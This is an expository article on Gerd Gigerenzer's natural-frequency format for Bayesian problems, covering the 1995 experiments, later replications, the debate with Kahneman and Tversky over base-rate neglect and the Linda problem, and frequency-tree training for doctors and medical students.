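# Gerd Gigerenzer's natural frequencies and the debate over teaching Bayesian reasoning

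## Natural frequencies and the 1995 experiments

Bayesian reasoning means revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. The formula for this, Bayes' rule, goes back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes, and since the 1960s psychologists have tested whether people's judgements follow it. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that far more people reach the right answer when the numbers are presented as counts of cases, now called natural frequencies, instead of probabilities. The finding added to a long dispute with Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and their successors over how rational people are. It also led to courses for doctors and students, and it is relevant to the rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong, who promote Bayes' rule as a habit of mind.

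### The mammography problem

The standard example, which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage adapted from David Eddy, concerns breast screening at age forty. Of the women who attend, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without cancer has a 9.6% chance of one. The task is to estimate how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

The 1% is the base rate, the share of the population that has the condition before any test. In the language of Bayes' rule it is the prior probability. The 80% is the hit rate, or sensitivity, and the 9.6% is the false-positive rate. The unknown is the positive predictive value, the share of people testing positive who really have the condition, and in a medical problem this is the posterior probability. Bayes' rule combines the three known numbers:

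positive predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

= (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ [(0.01 × 0.80) + (0.99 × 0.096)] = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

Most people guess far higher; Eddy reported that 95 of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%.

The same problem can be stated in terms of 1,000 women. Ten have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. That makes 8 + 95 = 103 women with a positive mammogram, of whom 8 have cancer, and 8 ÷ 103 is again 7.8%. The arithmetic is equivalent, but this version needs only one addition and one division. It also makes the surprising answer easy to accept, because the reader can see that the healthy group is large enough for even a modest error rate to produce many more false alarms than there are cancers.

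The counts in the second version are natural frequencies. They come from one sample, split first by disease and then by test result, so they reflect the base rate. The four resulting groups (8 sick women who test positive, 2 sick women who test negative, 95 healthy women who test positive and 895 healthy women who test negative) add up to the full 1,000.

Whole numbers alone do not simplify the calculation. Suppose a textbook states that 800 of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, as do 96 of 1,000 women without it. A reader who adds up the positives as before gets 800 ÷ 896, or 89%, which is far too high. The two groups are the same size here, but in the population women without cancer outnumber those with it by 99 to 1. These are normalised frequencies, and to use them the reader has to multiply by the base rates, as in the formula. A researcher who recruits 100 patients and 100 healthy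 controls also loses the base rate. Brase and Hill (2015) point out in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* that percentages have the same problem, because standardising the numbers destroys the nesting of one group within another, and with it the saving in computation.

### What psychologists believed before 1995

Enlightenment mathematicians such as Laplace regarded probability theory as a description of how sensible people think. Ward Edwards and his colleagues tested that idea in experiments in the 1960s and found it roughly right. People revised their estimates in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but Edwards called them conservative because they gave too much weight to the base rate and so revised too little.

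Kahneman and Tversky soon reversed the verdict, writing in 1972 that man "is not Bayesian at all". Their heuristics-and-biases programme attributed systematic errors of judgement to mental shortcuts. The most important one here was representativeness, in which people judge how probable a hypothesis is by how closely the evidence resembles it. On this account the typical mistake is base-rate neglect, which means giving the prior too little weight or none. By 1980 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel counted the error's robustness and generality among "matters of established fact". The pessimism spread well beyond psychology, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould concluded that human minds are not built to work by the rules of probability.

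Nearly all the experiments behind that conclusion had one thing in common. The participants got their numbers as probabilities or percentages.

### The case for counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought this invalidated the inference. A pocket calculator works on Arabic numerals, and someone who got rubbish after entering Roman numerals would be foolish to conclude that it cannot multiply. Similarly, researchers cannot find out whether the mind has a procedure for Bayesian inference by presenting numbers in a format that the procedure does not take. Bad answers to probability problems are evidence of how people reason with the notation they were given, and leave open how they would reason with another.

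Two arguments favored presenting the information as counts. The computational one doesn't depend on any theory of how the mind evolved. With probabilities, the solver has to subtract the base rate from one, multiply twice, add and divide, all in fractions. With natural frequencies, the solver needs only two whole numbers, the sick people who test positive and the healthy people who test positive, and has only to add and divide. The solver can ignore the base rate because the sizes of those two groups already reflect it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore called neglect of base rates "perfectly rational" for someone who learns from cases as they come. The classic error arises when people keep this habit after the numbers have been rescaled.

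The evolutionary argument adds another reason to expect people to reason well with counts. If natural selection shaped a capacity for statistical inference, it shaped one suited to counts gathered from experience, because percentages became common only in the 19th century. Before that, people and animals learned which things occur together by meeting cases one after another, which the psychologist Gernot Kleiter named natural sampling. Foraging bumblebees, ducks and rats respond closely to changes in how often food turns up, and people keep fairly good track of how often they meet particular words and letters. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a certain disease. Of those 10, 8 had a telltale symptom, as did 95 of the other 990 people. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs to remember only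 the 8 and the 95 to estimate the chance that the patient has the disease.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage derived their predictions from the computational comparison, so their experiments could test that argument more directly than the evolutionary one. A positive result would show that format matters, but not that evolution is the reason. Critics later proposed the nested-sets account, which holds that counts help only because they make clear which groups are contained in others.

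### Sixty students in Salzburg

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage paid 60 students at the University of Salzburg to take part in Study 1. Most studied psychology, and none were familiar with Bayes' theorem. The study used 15 problems, including the mammography problem and Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a taxi and an unreliable eyewitness. Each problem had four versions. The numbers were either probabilities or natural frequencies, and the information came either in the usual three pieces or in two, with part of the calculation already done.

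| Version | Information in the mammography problem | Bayesian solutions over all 15 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, three pieces | Base rate 1%, hit rate 80%, false-positive rate 9.6% | 16% |
| Probabilities, two pieces | 10.3% chance of a positive test; 0.8% chance of cancer together with a positive test | 28% |
| Natural frequencies, three pieces | 10 of 1,000 have cancer; 8 of these 10 test positive; 95 of the 990 others test positive | 46% |
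| Natural frequencies, two pieces | 103 of 1,000 test positive; 8 of 1,000 have cancer and test positive | 50% |

Every student worked through 30 tasks in two sessions a week apart, seeing each problem once with probabilities and once with counts. To rule out lucky guesses, an answer was scored as Bayesian only if it matched the Bayesian value to within rounding to a full percentage point and the student's written working showed a Bayesian calculation or a legitimate shortcut. The working could be a drawing. One participant in these studies invented a method of representing all cases as a beam and cutting pieces off both ends. Earlier studies had almost always looked at the final number alone, so the 46% and 50% reflect a stricter scoring standard than was usual.

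The crossed design showed that counts helped by more than reducing the number of figures to work with. Switching from probabilities to counts raised success by 30 percentage points when problems gave three pieces of information and by 22 when they gave two. Cutting three pieces to two raised it by 12 points with probabilities and by 4 with counts. The ordinary probability format had the lowest success rate in all 15 problems. However, the question changed along with the format. The frequency versions ended with a question about how many women in a new sample would have cancer, while the probability versions ended with one about a single woman. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found in related experiments that mixing the two, with counts in the text and a single-case question or the reverse, cut the benefit by roughly half. The 1995 figures therefore measure the combined effect of presenting counts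 and asking for a count.

The written working also showed how people went wrong. The most common error was to calculate only how often disease and a positive test occur together, which in the mammography problem gives 1% × 80% = 0.8%. Others gave the hit rate, 80%, as the answer, sometimes with a small adjustment. A smaller number subtracted the false-positive rate from the hit rate and got about 70%. The last two methods ignore the base rate, while the first uses it but leaves out the false positives. Across all the answers in Study 1, students neglected the false-positive rate in 31% of cases and the base rate in 32%, which suggests that base-rate neglect was only about half of the problem.

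### Percentages of a group

In Study 2, which they ran first, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested whether the benefit comes from describing groups of people instead of using the odd notion of a probability for one person. If so, "1% of women have breast cancer" should already help. If the computational argument is right, that wording should not help, because the numbers and the calculation are the same as with single-person probabilities.

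Fifteen students at the University of Konstanz each worked through 72 problems in six hour-long sessions over three weeks. Half the problems gave single-case probabilities and half gave percentages of a group. Of the 540 answers to each kind of problem, 66 were Bayesian with probabilities and 60 with percentages, so percentages gave no advantage. The sample was small, and every answer still had to be the probability of a single case, but the result fits the theory closely. It matters for anyone who writes health leaflets, where percentages of a group are an obvious choice.

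The same students were also inconsistent. Each saw every problem three times, with the information divided differently. The versions were mathematically identical, yet a student's highest and lowest answers differed by 40 percentage points on average. One student, Marc, put the risk to an unborn child from German measles at 0.1% once and at 95.7% another time. Students used the same method on all three versions in only 16 of 360 cases. They seem to have not known what to do with the numbers and tried something different each time, rather than to have had a stable bias.

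Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made these claims about elementary problems, with two hypotheses and a single piece of evidence. They thought counts were unlikely to produce Bayesian answers in problems with several interdependent clues. For elementary problems, they recommended teaching people to translate probabilities into frequencies instead of teaching them the formula.

### The size of the effect in later studies

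Two decades of replications followed. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, pooled them in a 2017 meta-analysis. They had presented an earlier stage of the work, covering 30 papers and 90 separate effects, at a conference as *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016). *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports the final averages as about 4% correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Visual aids such as tree diagrams raised the two figures to about 26% and 47%.

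So the effect is real and large, but three people in four still fail. On these averages, adding a diagram to a probability problem helps as much as switching to counts. But in one study, *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier (2015) found that tree diagrams and two-by-two tables raised students' success from 26% to 51% with natural frequencies and only from 2% to 6% with probabilities. The kind of diagram may explain the discrepancy. A tree with percentages on its branches leaves the reader with the same multiplications as the text, whereas a picture with one small figure per person supplies counts even when the text gives probabilities.

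The 24% is far below the 46% and 50% of 1995, and the studies differ mainly in who took part and under what conditions. The Salzburg students were paid and had unlimited time, and they spent over an hour on average in the first session. Brase and Hill note that students who take part unpaid, as a course requirement, tend to do less well. Numeracy also matters. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who scored high in numeracy. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, recorded a much higher rate among untrained medical students, with 68% correct with natural frequencies against 34% with probabilities. Scoring cannot explain why the 24% is lower than the 1995 results, because the 1995 criterion was stricter than most. The format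 still seems to be effective, since the rate for probabilities also fell, from 16% to 4%, and the gap between the formats shrank much less, from 30 percentage points to 20.

Practice probably contributed as well. In Salzburg the share of Bayesian solutions rose from 30% in the first session to 38% in the second, without any feedback. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, have since measured the effect of practice directly in 256 British adults, who solved natural-frequency problems about a fictitious disease. In the groups that received neither feedback nor help, success on the four test problems rose from 35% to 60% for questions about positive results, and from 43% to 74% for questions about negative ones, after six other problems in between. Experiments that pose only one or two problems test people near the start of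 this improvement, while the 1995 averages include much of it.

### People who turn the counts back

In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) examined people's calculations to find out why some still go wrong with the 8 and the 95 in front of them. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of them future mathematics teachers, one problem in probabilities and one in natural frequencies, and asked them to write down every step.

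In 49% of the problems with natural frequencies, the students converted the counts back into probabilities and calculated with those. Only 18% of the probability problems prompted the opposite move. The choice went with a very large difference in success:

| Format of the problem | Calculated with natural frequencies | Calculated with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 61% correct | 9% correct |
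| Probabilities | 53% correct | 13% correct |

In the table, students' performance depended much less on the format they were given than on the format they used in their working. Students who were given counts but abandoned them did no better than students who never saw any. Weber and colleagues suspect an *Einstellung* effect, the tendency to apply a familiar method even when an easier one is available. German schools drill calculation with probabilities for years, and many students may feel that counting people is not proper mathematics.

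The students chose their own method, so the table could show only that those who understood the problem preferred counts. But the future teachers at academic secondary schools, who had the strongest mathematical training, used counts no more often than the rest (32% against 35%), even though they solved more of the problems (50% against 21%). This is evidence against that explanation. The rate of switching away from counts may be higher here than in most studies, because Weber and colleagues deliberately asked for a "proportion", which a student can state either way. The usual natural-frequency question ends with blanks for "___ out of ___", which encourages people to use counts.

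Even among the students who were given counts and kept using them, 39% failed. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, observe that a standard problem of this kind only requires adding two whole numbers, which undergraduates and even children can do, but that many adults still do not manage it or will not make the effort. Pighin and colleagues found that few of the wrong answers in their own study fit the standard categories of error.

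## The dispute over why frequencies help and whether biases are real

Both sides accepted that natural frequencies reduce errors such as base-rate neglect. They disagreed about why, and about whether the errors show a flaw in the mind. These questions are partly independent, so a psychologist could agree with Kahneman and Tversky that the errors are real and with Gigerenzer about why natural frequencies help.

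### Gigerenzer's charges

*How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991), published four years before the Salzburg experiments, argued that most of the famous errors do not violate probability theory. Experimenters had asked about single cases, such as how likely it is that a particular man is an engineer. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a long series, so they hold that a single case has no probability. The mathematician Richard von Mises wrote that the term "probability", applied to a single event, "has no meaning at all for us". Subjectivists accept probabilities for single events but require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. In Gigerenzer's view, an experimenter who marks an answer wrong is applying the standard of one school.

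Gigerenzer supported this with an experiment on overconfidence. Eighty people answered questions such as which of two cities is larger, and said how sure they were of each answer. Their average confidence was 67%, but they got only 52% right. After every 50 questions, they also estimated how many of the 50 they had got right. Those estimates averaged 52%, and the true figure was 53%. The overconfidence disappeared when the experimenters compared estimated frequencies with actual frequencies.

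Gigerenzer also objected that psychologists applied formulas without checking the assumptions behind them. In one well-known problem, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. Of 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School, almost half thought that a person who tests positive has a 95% chance of being ill, and only 18% gave the official answer of 2%. But the problem omits the hit rate and does not specify that the person was chosen at random from the population. Doctors mostly test people who already have symptoms, and 1 in 1,000 is the wrong base rate for those people.

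The same objection applied to one of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known demonstrations. They gave students personality sketches, telling one group that the sketches were drawn at random from files on 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another that the files covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The two groups' guesses about who was an engineer hardly differed. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let students draw the sketches from an urn themselves, the guesses came closer to the Bayesian answer than to base-rate neglect. One sketch, of a man called Dick, gave no clue to whether he was an engineer or a lawyer, so the two groups' guesses should have differed by about 40 percentage points. In published results the difference ranged from 0 to 37 points. It was largest when students read about Dick first, before they had begun judging people by their hobbies and politics. People used the base rate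 in some conditions and ignored it in others, which is hard to reconcile with Bar-Hillel's "established fact".

His other main charge was that representativeness is too vague to test. In the engineer problem, it means how closely a sketch resembles the students' idea of an engineer. Saying that students judge by resemblance and ignore the base rate only restates the finding. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, added that the programme predicts neither this result nor its opposite, because it can explain both equally easily. If people give the base rate too much weight, a researcher can say that they anchored on it.

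### The 1996 exchange

Kahneman and Tversky replied in a 1996 *Psychological Review* article that accused Gigerenzer of "a striking mismatch between the rhetoric and the record". They said he had attributed to them assumptions they never made, then refuted those assumptions with data that repeated their own findings.

Their best example was the effect of frequencies. In 1983 they had described a health survey of 100 men and asked how many had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, so it cannot be larger. When they asked for percentages, 65% of participants gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for numbers of men, only 25% did. So they had reported that frequencies reduce errors eight years before Gigerenzer's chapter.

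Kahneman and Tversky also pointed to errors in frequency judgements. Participants estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text have "n" as the second-last letter and, later in the same questionnaire, how many end in "-ing". The typical estimate for "-ing" was nearly three times higher, although every word ending in "-ing" also has "n" as its second-last letter. Gigerenzer had imagined a physician who learns the value of a symptom from the patients she has seen. In response, they cited an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which participants diagnosed 250 cases one after another, with immediate feedback. By Kahneman and Tversky's account, the participants still ignored how rare one of the two diseases was.

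In his reply, Gigerenzer denied having claimed that all frequency judgements are sound. His models specified which ones would be, and the 1995 analysis, for instance, predicted that natural frequencies would help but relative frequencies would not. He pointed out that Gluck and Bower had concluded only that people underuse base rates, a weaker claim than the one Kahneman and Tversky attributed to them. He conceded that Kahneman and Tversky had been the first to show the effect of frequencies on problems like the heart-attack one, but noted that they had not mentioned it in four pages of discussion. He thought it was pointless to count the studies in which a bias appears or disappears, and that psychologists instead needed models precise enough to predict when it would do either.

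The two sides disagreed less about the facts on frequencies than their tone suggests. Kahneman and Tversky's complaint had some basis, because the 1991 chapter's title promised to make illusions disappear and the chapter concluded that the mind acts "as if it were a frequentist". Gigerenzer's position in 1995 was more careful. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a blog review of the exchange, Collins finds that the two sides broadly agreed on frequencies and considers Gigerenzer's strongest point to be his demand for proper models of the thinking process.

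Gigerenzer and his opponents continued to disagree about norms. He still held that the laws of probability are not a general standard for judgements about single events. That is awkward for the 1995 experiments, in which he and Hoffrage used Bayes' rule to score answers about a single woman. He could reply that he was using his opponents' standard to test their claim. But a woman with a positive mammogram wants to know about her own case, and a theory of good reasoning that doesn't cover it is of limited use. Gigerenzer continued his wider criticism in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), where he accused economists of seeing biases even where there are none.

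### The Linda problem

Both sides treated the Linda problem as a test case. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 participants, 85% chose the second. This error is called the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller.

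Asking for counts instead of probabilities sharply reduces the conjunction error in the Linda problem. In two experiments by Klaus Fiedler, 91% and 83% of participants made the error when they ranked the descriptions of Linda by probability, but only 22% and 17% did when he asked how many women like Linda fit each description.

Gigerenzer thought the original answer was often reasonable anyway. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean plausible, and between 20% and 50% of participants seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. On that reading, the two options don't overlap, so choosing "bank teller and feminist" doesn't violate any rule of probability.

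Kahneman and Tversky tried to show in 1996 that resemblance affects frequency judgements too. They asked some students how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers, and others how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group gave higher numbers. Among students who estimated both, 64% obeyed the rule that the second number cannot exceed the first. Gigerenzer objected that nobody in the separate groups had contradicted themselves, because nobody had seen both questions. Kahneman and Tversky answered that by this logic a trial could not show that one drug is better than another unless every patient took both. Collins sides with them, and the analogy is sound. The difference between the separate groups shows that Linda's description distorts the estimates, even though it cannot show that any one student was inconsistent.

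Ralph Hertwig, a collaborator of Gigerenzer's, suspected that the word "and" caused the difference. If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests include people who are only one or the other. Students in Munich estimated on average that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". The average was 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

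Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) tested a wording that both men accepted as unambiguous, "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig predicted that this wording would eliminate the error, and Kahneman predicted that the error would remain. Each participant estimated how many women fit only one of the descriptions being compared, and some also estimated unrelated ones, such as high school teachers. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test without unrelated descriptions on 1,032 people recruited online. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 women like Linda.

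| Experiment | Unrelated descriptions | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, third | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The first and third experiments supported Kahneman and the second supported Hertwig, which Kahneman admitted was a complete surprise to him. He suggested that people think more analytically when they have only one description. Hertwig noticed that the five unrelated descriptions had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the one for "bank tellers and are feminists", so an experimenter could create or remove the error by choosing what else to ask. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one of the causes, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions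 override representativeness.

The larger replication supports Kahneman on the wording. Like the one experiment that had supported Hertwig, it omitted unrelated descriptions, and the error appeared equally with both phrases. But Chandrashekar and colleagues also used a second character from 2001, James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. People estimated that 18.4 of 100 men like James were Republicans and that about 15 were Republicans and artists, so their estimates did not show the error. A character who fits one description well and the other badly does not always produce the fallacy.

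Other researchers checked how people understood the question. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, found that most participants read "and" as meaning both things at once, but many of them still made the error, with frequencies as well as with probabilities. They also listed the "but not" combination as a separate option, so that participants had no reason to read "but not" into the simple option. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson used bets instead of the word "probable" and again found that people often made the error. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, reported that psychologists had published about a hundred papers on the fallacy and that none of the controls for misreading had eliminated it. Misreading therefore explains some of the wrong answers about Linda, but the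 error is real. It also depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question, which counts against treating it as a fixed property of the mind.

### What nested sets explain

Kahneman and Tversky thought counts help because a question about 100 people leads the reader to think about the members of a group instead of its typical member. This makes it easier to notice that one group lies inside another. The idea developed into the nested-sets account, which Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez, and Steven Sloman and colleagues, applied to Bayesian problems. In 2007 Aron Barbey and Sloman connected it with the theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. In their view, ordinary probabilities prompt people to give an intuitive answer that ignores the base rate, whereas seeing the subsets prompts them to work out the ratio.

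Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that these critics had confused natural frequencies with frequencies of any kind, and that their 1995 analysis already included subset relations. Brase and Hill list four occasions on which critics reintroduced natural sampling under a new name, such as "nested-set relations". The complaint is largely fair, because the simpler arithmetic described in 1995 depends on that nesting.

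The real difference concerns evolution. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that the mind has mechanisms designed to take in and produce frequencies. If so, the same nested numbers should help less when they do not describe repeated cases, whereas on the nested-sets account they should help just as much. On the evolutionary view, the most helpful diagrams should be those that show individuals people can count, while on the nested-sets view any diagram that shows which group contains which should help. The nested-sets account also implies that people who are good at deliberate reasoning should do better even with counts, whereas an evolved capacity should require less deliberate reasoning.

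Girotto and Gonzalez tested the first of these predictions with a problem about one patient, Mary, that gave her "chances" out of 10 of showing a symptom. Participants did well, although the problem concerned a single case. Brase and Hill reply that 3 chances out of 10 is effectively a frequency. Brase gave people such problems and then asked how they had understood the numbers. Natural frequencies produced more correct answers than chances did, and among the people given chances, those who had thought of frequencies did better than those who had thought of probabilities. This is some evidence for the evolutionary side, but people chose their own interpretation, and those who were better at such problems may have been more inclined to picture cases.

 

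The evidence on diagrams is also mixed. Brase found that arrays of small icons helped much more than overlapping circles, and that circles filled with dots fell in between, which suggests that being able to count individuals matters. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues kept the type of diagram constant and varied how realistic the icons were. Fenwick and colleagues report that realism made no difference and that pictures helped only when they clarified subset relations that the text had obscured.

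The evidence on numeracy fits the nested-sets account better. In Chapman and Liu's experiment, natural frequencies helped mainly the more numerate students, and other researchers found that working memory and a habit of reflection predict success even when problems use counts. Brase replies that able people are better at turning a written problem into a form that suits the mind. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test because the theory can then fit either result. The best evidence for the other side comes from studies of children, which show that people need very little mathematical skill if they have enough support. When Gigerenzer and colleagues presented natural frequencies as icons, most fourth-graders found the exact answer, as did most children with dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with numbers.

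Sirota and colleagues also compared the two explanations in a training study. They taught some students with problems worded as frequencies and others with problems worded as chances, using diagrams in both courses. After the training, 64% to 74% of answers were correct, and a week later about 55% were. The Bayes factor was 5, meaning the results were five times as probable if the two courses work equally well as if they do not. Sirota and colleagues concluded that students had learned to see the nested structure without needing to translate anything into frequencies. A factor of 5 is moderate evidence, and Brase's objection to "chances" applies here too. Even so, the study counts against the view that the word "frequency", or the idea of repeated cases, is essential.

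### Frequencies as one tool among several

By 2026 the two camps had less to disagree about. Fenwick and colleagues treat the camps' theories as complementary and borrow Gigerenzer's "adaptive toolbox" framework, in which people choose from a stock of strategies to suit the task. Natural frequencies and set diagrams make some of these strategies easier for beginners to use. Experts may have others, which would explain why a minority solves probability problems without help. This account is still a research programme, and its central proposal, to study how experts reach their answers, is mostly a plan.

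Some of the evidence fits neither camp's original theory. Krynski and Tenenbaum raised success on the mammography problem from 16% to 42% by naming harmless cysts as a cause of the false positives. Later studies found that causal explanations sometimes made errors smaller without producing correct answers. Woike and colleagues compared more than 10,000 answers to probability problems with six exact rules, including Bayes' rule and representativeness. The rules together accounted for about 64% of the answers. Because this version of representativeness predicts a specific number, it partly answers Gigerenzer's old complaint about vagueness.

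The evidence has gone most against the claim that evolution gave people a mechanism for statistical inference that needs frequencies as its input. Training with chances worked about as well as training with frequencies, and success with frequencies still varies with numeracy. Stegmüller and colleagues found that when people judged how often cancer and a positive test occur together, they were more accurate with probabilities in three of five layouts. This was because those layouts gave the probability directly, whereas with frequencies people had to find and combine two counts. The result is evidence against a privileged format, but the computational argument of 1995 would predict it, since people did better with whichever version required fewer steps.

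## Training doctors and students to interpret test results

When doctors are given test statistics as probabilities, they interpret them no better than the Salzburg students did. In the 1990s Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had an interviewer visit 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf. The physicians had practised for 14 years on average, and some ran clinics. Each worked through four problems about real diagnostic tests, two in probabilities and two in natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, report that on the mammography problem 2 of the 24 physicians given probabilities (8%) came close to the right answer, compared with 11 of the 24 given natural frequencies (46%). Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (2004), in *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, report averages of 10% and 46% over all four problems.

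They describe one man as typical of the group, a 59-year-old dermatologist who directed a university clinic. On the mammography problem he added the false-positive rate to the hit rate, got 90%, and said, "Oh, what nonsense. I can't do it." He suggested that the interviewer test his daughter, a medical student. The second problem also used probabilities, and he got it wrong too. The last two used natural frequencies, and he solved both, calling the first of these "so easy".

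Natural frequencies also brought physicians' wrong answers closer to the correct one. When given probabilities, physicians often made two of the Salzburg students' mistakes, giving the hit rate as their answer or subtracting the false-positive rate from it. When given natural frequencies, their most common mistake was to give the base rate alone. For a rare disease, the base rate is much closer to the correct answer, so the average error of the wrong answers fell from 51 percentage points to 29.

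### Other evidence on untrained doctors

Other groups of doctors have done little better. Of 160 gynaecologists, only 21% correctly answered a breast-cancer problem that used probabilities. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, report that this rose to 87% with natural frequencies. The second figure came after a training session, so it reflects the teaching and a second attempt as well as the new format.

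Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students of psychology and medicine eight problems stated in percentages. At least 65% of participants got each problem wrong, and 93% got one about a PCR test for the coronavirus wrong. Participants also rated how certain they were, which allowed the researchers to distinguish guesses from confident mistakes. On a scale from −4 (always wrong and very certain) to +4 (always right and very certain), the physicians averaged −0.55 and the students −0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. The 19 specialists and senior physicians averaged −0.15, and the 11 junior doctors averaged −1.24. Experience may therefore help, but these groups were small, and people who reason well may be more likely to reach senior posts.

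Health workers also make mistakes of this kind when they advise patients. One of Gigerenzer's team visited 20 German public health centres as a client, took 20 HIV tests, and asked each counsellor what a positive result would mean for a heterosexual man in no known risk group. Fifteen of the 20 said he would be 99.9% or 100% certain to have the virus. On the figures Hoffrage and Gigerenzer use, of every 10,000 such men, about one is infected and will test positive, and one uninfected man will also test positive, so the right answer was about 50%. None of the counsellors explained the risk in natural frequencies.

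Having encountered Bayes' rule before seems to do little to help doctors interpret test results. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer also gave their four problems to 96 people who were near the end of medical training or had just finished it. The 40% who had heard of the rule solved 19% of the problems stated as probabilities, and the others solved 17%. Some wrote that Bayes' rule would give the answer but that they had forgotten the rule.

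### Teaching the formula or teaching the tree

Rule training teaches students to identify the base rate, hit rate and false-positive rate in a problem and put them into the formula. Representation training teaches them to turn the problem into natural frequencies, usually by drawing a tree. Take a stool test for bowel cancer, with a base rate of 0.3%, a hit rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The student works through it as follows:

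1. Choose a population large enough to give whole numbers, such as 10,000 people.
2. Split it by the base rate. Thirty people have bowel cancer and 9,970 do not.
3. Split each group by test result. Of the 30 with cancer, 15 test positive. Of the 9,970 without it, about 300 do.
4. Compare the positives. Of 315 people who test positive, 15 have cancer, which is just under 5%.

A student with rule training would instead calculate (0.003 × 0.5) ÷ (0.003 × 0.5 + 0.997 × 0.03), which also comes to just under 5%. A student who forgets where a number goes in the formula has little to help them work it out, whereas each step of the tree follows from the one before.

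In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared two computer tutorials. One taught Bayes' formula, and the other taught students to build frequency trees and grids. All the test problems gave probabilities, so students in the frequency group had to convert them to frequencies themselves. In one of the studies, according to Hoffrage and colleagues, the frequency tutorial raised correct answers from 10% to 90%, and the formula tutorial raised them from zero to about 65%. Five weeks later the frequency group was still at 90%, but the formula group had fallen to about 20%.

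How well students retained rule training depended on motivation. Fenwick and colleagues point out that rule learners kept their accuracy at about 70% when Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer paid them for good performance. Interviews showed that some had reviewed the material to earn the bonus. People can therefore retain the formula if they rehearse it, but students remembered the tree without rehearsal. The tree still has a considerable advantage for doctors, who have little reason to review a formula they seldom use.

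Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage tried both methods in an ordinary classroom, giving medical students a one-hour lesson with examples from human genetics. Before the lesson, almost none of the students could solve a problem stated in probabilities. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned to use frequencies could solve one, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula. The 47% is well below the 90% from the computer tutorials, but it is probably a better guide to what a single lesson in a medical school can achieve.

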